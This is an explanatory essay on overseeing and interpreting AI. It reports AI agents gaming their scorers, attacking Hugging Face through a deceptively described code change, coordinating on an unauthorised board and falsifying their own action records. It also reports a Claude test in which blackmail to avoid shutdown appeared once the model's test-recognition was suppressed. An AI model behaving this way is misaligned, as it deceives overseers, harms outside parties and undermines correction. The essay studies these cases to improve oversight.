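In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to measure how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between an overseer and a more capable system. They treat oversight as a game between the two and measure ability on the Elo scale used in chess. In an ordinary game, a player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9% of the points. They estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if overseers worked in a chain, each helping to supervise a somewhat stronger system.

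| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about flaws planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseer's chance of success therefore depends heavily on the kind of contest. In Debate she does far better than the gap would suggest, but in the last two games she does hardly any better. Her success rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger. These rates come from a model fitted to games between AI systems, so they are only a rough guide to what people could do.

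An overseer who catches only 10% of planted flaws can still be useful if an AI system has to get many flaws past her. If she has an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 flaws, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Once she catches one, people know that the system plants flaws and can stop using it. But she is nearly useless if the first flaw she misses does irreversible damage.

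### Plans without a proof checker

Most things people want from an AI aren't theorems. Microsoft first developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Engineers can use tools like it to prove, for example, that a chemical plant's control program never opens two particular valves at once. But they can't use them to prove that the plant is safe, because nobody has written down everything that "safe" includes.

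Air conditioners also show how people can check the wrong statement, as somebody might with a theorem in Lean. Early refrigerants such as ammonia were poisonous. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors came up with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which neither burn nor poison people. Midgley demonstrated both properties to an audience of chemists by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. The tests were sound, but they didn't cover what CFCs do in the atmosphere. Almost half a century later, in 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica.

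The inventors of CFCs were not trying to fool anybody, but an AI that searches for a plan that will pass people's tests may find one that passes for the wrong reasons, whether or not it intends harm. If the plan also depends on facts the testers don't know, they cannot tell which test they left out. Some researchers hope to get around this by identifying the AI's aims from its internal workings.

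A society can use more judges than an individual can, which helps as long as they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of serious flaws, all three will miss one flaw in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same ones. The programs that checked the Riemann proof were deliberately different, but AI models often aren't. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* how he asks two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument. He finds their objections useful, but because their errors aren't independent, he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter and reads the argument himself. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where mathematicians examine and correct AI results together, which would bring in people who are less likely to share a model's blind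 spots.

Having more people to check a proof doesn't help if most of them can't see it. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, has a firm mathematical foundation. But it has shown the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

Trials can test a plan on a small scale before everyone depends on it. As with audits, finding a harm that affects one person in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of participants, which is expensive but possible. However, a two-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes ten years to appear, no matter how many people take part. The only way to find such a harm is to wait, which is difficult when rivals are not waiting and the next system arrives in a few months.

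Long records make the late effects easier to find. The British scientists noticed the loss of ozone because their station had measured ozone since the 1950s, so they knew what was normal. No one person had to understand the atmosphere or remember nearly thirty years of readings. But somebody had decided to measure ozone long before any sign of trouble, and a society can't keep records of everything an AI's plans might affect.

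If a company has to pay for the damage its AI causes, it has a reason to check plans that nobody on its staff can explain before acting on them. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes an informal version of this liability among mathematicians, the norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI now lets people publish arguments without being able to do any of these things.

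The threat of having to pay for harm is weaker when the harm appears decades later, because by then the company may no longer exist or nobody may be able to trace the cause. It is weaker still if the damage is more than any company could pay for. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer they damaged is slowly recovering. That damage built up gradually enough for people to discover their mistake and stop, but an AI's plan might not allow them as much time.

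## Can machines be trusted to explain other machines?

When a trial would take too long to reveal the harm in an AI's plan, people could instead look inside the AI to try to find out what it is aiming at. But a large model has billions of internal numbers, and people already can't keep up with what such systems write. A society would probably need other AI systems to do most of this work. Its understanding would then depend on whether those systems explain things correctly, and on whether people learn from the explanations or merely accept them.

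### Reading words from inside a network

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe the Jacobian lens, a method for reading words that Claude is ready to use but hasn't written.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token of text, and each layer of the network updates the list. The last layer's list determines which token comes next, but the lists in the middle layers mean nothing to a reader. The lens translates them in four steps:

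1. The researchers take the list h at a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change in each number would alter the last layer's list, at the same token and at later ones.
2. They do this for a thousand prompts and average the results, which gives one grid of numbers, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new list h, they multiply it by J. This estimates what h would contribute to the last layer in an average context.
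4. They apply the model's own final step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, the scores are

softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the list, W is the model's own table for converting it into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The averaging in step 2 matters because a pattern might push the model toward "lemon" in one sentence for reasons peculiar to that sentence. What survives a thousand prompts is a more general readiness to say "lemon".

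Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the calculation. That alone would be only a correlation, so the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with an equally strong pattern for "ant", and Claude answered 6. When they swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, all four answers changed to match. This is a better explanation than the heat maps of the retina network because people can use it to predict what would change if something were different.

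It is harder to say how much of the model's behaviour the lens explains. The patterns it finds, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. But a small share of activity can have a large effect. In one experiment, Claude silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split the pattern for each item into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7% of its variation, and the rest. They then used each part, at equal strength, to try to switch Claude's choice to a new item. The J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

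Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude's multi-step reasoning drops to near zero when researchers suppress the J-space altogether. Claude still writes fluently, answers multiple-choice questions and finds facts in a passage about as well as before. So the lens seems to cover much of the model's step-by-step reasoning but little of its routine work.

The lens can mislead people who rely on it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The network used the same fact in two ways, and the lens captured only one of them.

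In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic tested its own models, though it released the code. *J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### How far interpretability can go

Anthropic calls the lens imperfect but is optimistic that it can catch safety problems that other monitoring would miss. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence that the lens can help when they tried it on a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, where the model's code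 looked unremarkable, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", but it showed no such words in an unmodified model.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI, though it could be a useful safeguard alongside others. Circuit tracing, an earlier Anthropic method that diagrams the internal steps leading to an output, gave its developers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

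In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) doubt that even a complete map of a neural network's circuits would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map hasn't given them a meaningful understanding of how it works.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different goals. People need to understand far less about a model to detect that it is about to falsify data than to explain everything it does. A partial explanation may be enough if it covers the part that matters, but it is hard to know whether it does. With the sabotaging model, the researchers knew there was something to find. If the lens shows only harmless words in a new model, the model may have no harmful aim, or it may have one that the lens doesn't detect.

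### Concepts without words

Anyone who interprets a network by looking for concepts that have words will miss the concepts that don't. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. When researchers find a pattern in a network that correlates with how cheerful or gloomy a text is, they tend to call it "sentiment". The pattern probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, and the familiar label makes the difference easy to overlook.

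Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. A good word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never be useful again, while "thing" conveys almost nothing. They think a complete description of a network is likewise too specific, and a test of its outputs too general.

They tried this by adding a word to a model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent the new word. With two such words, they could control the length and variety of the model's answers. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. A person can put this word in a prompt and study the responses, so she can refer to the concept before she understands it. She still has to learn what it means from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts.

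One objection is that people can combine existing words instead of inventing new ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but they think it would often be too clumsy to use. They ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. On this view, a lack of vocabulary makes understanding harder but not impossible, and a society is much better placed than an individual to overcome it. Chess players worked out terms like "fork" and "pin" over many games and discussions, and a beginner can now learn them in minutes.

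The new concept also has to be within the learner's reach. If a machine's concept is ten steps beyond anything people know, coining a word for it won't help until somebody has found the steps in between.

Some concepts may be beyond the reach of any such series of steps. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that a language model may use "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might be able to locate one, measure when it is active and show how altering it changes the model's behaviour, but be unable to say what it represents.

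Part of their argument is about counting. There are infinitely many finite descriptions, but people could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a network's internal numbers could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be a larger infinity of ways to sort its states into two groups, too many to number like this. Most of these groupings would therefore have no finite description.

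The mathematics is right, but it is about possible distinctions, and Pierucci and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that lie outside human concepts. Everything a real network computes has a finite description, made up of its file of numbers and the rules for running it. A xeno-representation would lack a description that people could *understand*, and counting can't show that such distinctions exist.

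One experiment might help measure the vocabulary problem. In a technique that Pierucci and colleagues mention, one program describes a network's internal state in ordinary language and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Whatever the second program can't rebuild was lost in the description. The technique is promising, but its results would need careful interpretation. A poor reconstruction might only mean that the first program writes bad descriptions, and a good reconstruction might rely on a code that the two programs share but people don't understand.

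The Jacobian lens can't show whether the model is beyond human understanding. More than 90% of the model's internal activity lies outside the J-space, but much of that may be grammar and other routine processing, and some may be concepts that take two or three ordinary words to express.

### What a system knows and what a person would believe

An explanation in familiar words can still be false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates a similar problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations reflect the theft, but the owners see the picture and think the diamond is safe.

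The owners would like to train a second program, a "reporter", to read the AI's internal numbers and report whether the diamond is there. But they can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves. A reporter that passes on the AI's own information about the diamond would get all of those cases right, but so would one that works out what a person looking at the camera footage would believe.

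| What has happened | Reports what the AI knows | Reports what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty vault | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a picture of it | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The owners need the report most in the last case, but they can't train on that case because they don't know it is happening.

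A society can do better than one owner, up to a point, by installing more cameras, staging thefts and training the reporter on harder cases. But a reporter of the second kind would then learn to predict what this better-equipped society would believe, so it would still be wrong whenever the society was.

Experiments like the swap from "spider" to "ant" help because they don't depend on whether a report sounds right to a person. If researchers replaced a pattern for "stolen" with one for "safe", and the AI stopped acting as if there had been a theft, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that the pattern carries information the AI acts on. Claude kept writing Spanish after researchers changed the word in its J-space, and a guard might likewise act on a theft through some process that nobody was reading.

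### Seventy thousand messages in six days

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outsiders to find out what the agents had been doing and why. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three learned during six days at OpenAI, over three visits.

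The three investigators had two main records. One was a message board that nobody had authorised, where about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had 18 working days between them. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person reading 160,000 tokens a day would need 8,125 working days, or more than 30 years, to read them all.

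The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One agent would often direct many others, which sorted messages into categories, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and the analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation". The pages were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

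The investigators checked what they could, including whether the transcripts were complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though because of gaps, the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. This is a strong check because whether a message appears in a transcript has a clear yes-or-no answer. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

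About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

The agents' language was strange but could be translated. One message ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it wanted suggestions because nothing else in the target program used the output of the flaw it had to exploit. Other agents seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. They also called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer illegitimately and expected the scorer to disqualify it. This term came from the agents, but it can be explained in one sentence, and the investigators use it throughout their report.

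Wijk and colleagues are much less sure about the analysis itself. One of their agents left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They expect there are other mistakes they haven't caught. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but no human could have done the work in the time available.

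GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the episode. It made the account worse by replying that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

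The analysis could even have been dishonest. About 5% of the agents in the incident were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have. How reassuring this is depends on how good they were at spotting lies. Suppose that, before they checked, there was a 20% chance of the analysis containing a lie. Finding none would lower that chance to about 2% if they would have noticed a lie 90% of the time, but only to about 18% if they would have noticed one 10% of the time.

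Other gaps came from limits on the investigation, not from AI. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning but could publish only 30, so the public knows less than they do. They also had no access to the model that most of the agents ran on, and had agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation should cover this, and acknowledges that it might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. We therefore have a fairly good account of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but not of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

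### Hiding from the explainer

Even if an AI system is no cleverer than the society trying to explain it, the society's explanations may fail if the system behaves differently in tests or if the record that people rely on is wrong.

Anthropic found an example of the first in one of its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never tried blackmail, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, so it had apparently recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its earlier good behaviour was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed, though the researchers were able to discover this.

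The METR investigation is an example of the second. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and obvious once someone looked, but GPT-5.6 Sol's search for such cases missed some. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic reader that they expected to check their transcripts, although OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

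Many developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer. This works only if this reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI has reported that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from such evidence, fell in GPT-6 Astra.

Concealment, like a cipher, deprives people of facts rather than the ability to understand them. It is worse in one respect, because people who find an encrypted message know that something is hidden. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had no strong reason to think the agents helping him would sabotage the work, but he expects this probably won't stay true.

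People can partly protect themselves by keeping records where agents can't alter them and by using explainers from a different company than the system under study. They can also plant faults and count how many the explainer finds, which would give an estimate of the detection rate, something Wijk and colleagues didn't have. Anthropic's model with the sabotaged code was a test of this sort. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because people can plant only faults they have thought of.

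Developers could also make the lens less reliable by training against it. If they train a model until the lens shows nothing alarming, they may have removed the harmful aim or only the words that revealed it. Gurnee and colleagues have shown that training can change what the lens shows. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its J-space even when nobody interrupted, and its behaviour improved. Removing those patterns largely undid the improvement, so in this case they had helped produce it.

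### When help weakens understanding

Even if a machine's explanations are correct and honest, people still have to learn from them. Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, worries that AI which at first supports people's thinking can end up replacing it. He proposes experiments in which people get used to an AI system and are then tested on what they can still do without it. He hasn't run them, but other researchers have run very similar ones.

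In Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial, programmers who had learned with AI averaged 50% on a quiz taken without it, while those who had learned without AI averaged 67%. Among the AI users, those who asked it conceptual questions did far better than those who had it write their code, although this may be because keener learners asked more questions.

Zhu and colleagues cite two studies of students with opposite results. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey unrestricted help from a chatbot during maths practice. When the researchers took the chatbot away, those students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. Kestin and colleagues found that physics students at Harvard learned more from a carefully structured AI tutor than from a good class. Whether the technology strengthens or weakens understanding apparently depends on whether it makes students do the thinking.

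All three studies cover things people already knew how to teach. When an AI discovers something new, there may be no curriculum and no teacher who can tell whether the student has understood it.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that scientists who use AI may think they understand more than they do. These scientists may also come to explore only the questions that AI handles well, and mistake these for all the questions there are. This second illusion is a particular danger for societies, whose advantage over individuals depends partly on their members exploring different questions. Messeri and Crockett support the warning with arguments and research on human psychology, but they don't measure how often these illusions occur.

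People don't necessarily need to understand an AI to learn from it. Zhu and colleagues draw on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that people can understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model that helped them. The physicists who worked out why an extra ring of light reduces noise in a gravitational-wave detector understand the ring, whether or not they know how the program arrived at it. So AI could greatly extend people's understanding of the world while remaining poorly understood itself.

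Riva proposes taking the AI away to test whether it has extended someone's understanding or replaced it, but this may be too strict. Few scientists could do their work without computers, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand their work. It seems fairer to let people keep the AI and see whether they notice when it is wrong. The METR investigators noticed some of the AI's errors, but they can't say how often they missed one.

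### Testing the people who decide

The people who decide whether to release an AI system most need to understand it. They often rely on a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but one written by an AI is not evidence that any person does.

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed assessing the decision-maker's understanding directly, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. She would have to make and defend the claim that she understands four things well enough: the decision, why she has framed it as she has, the system in the setting where people will use it, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, she would show that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions,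 challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 abilities. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues worked through two examples of the method, one about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent and the other about the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them, so it is unclear how well they would work.

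Zhu and colleagues warn that any assessment may mistake rehearsed answers for understanding. Predictions are probably harder to rehearse than explanations. Someone who had read only a summary of the Hugging Face attack could explain that the agents were trying to fool their scorer. She would need to know much more about the agents to predict what they would have done if every task had been possible, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI could predict that with confidence.

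For the most serious decisions, Barrett and colleagues expect the necessary understanding to be spread across many people and documents, so testing one person wouldn't be enough. They add that it may be useful for people to recognize that they can't understand a highly advanced AI. A decision-maker who fails most of the 20 tests, and whose colleagues can't supply the missing understanding, has a good reason not to release the system.
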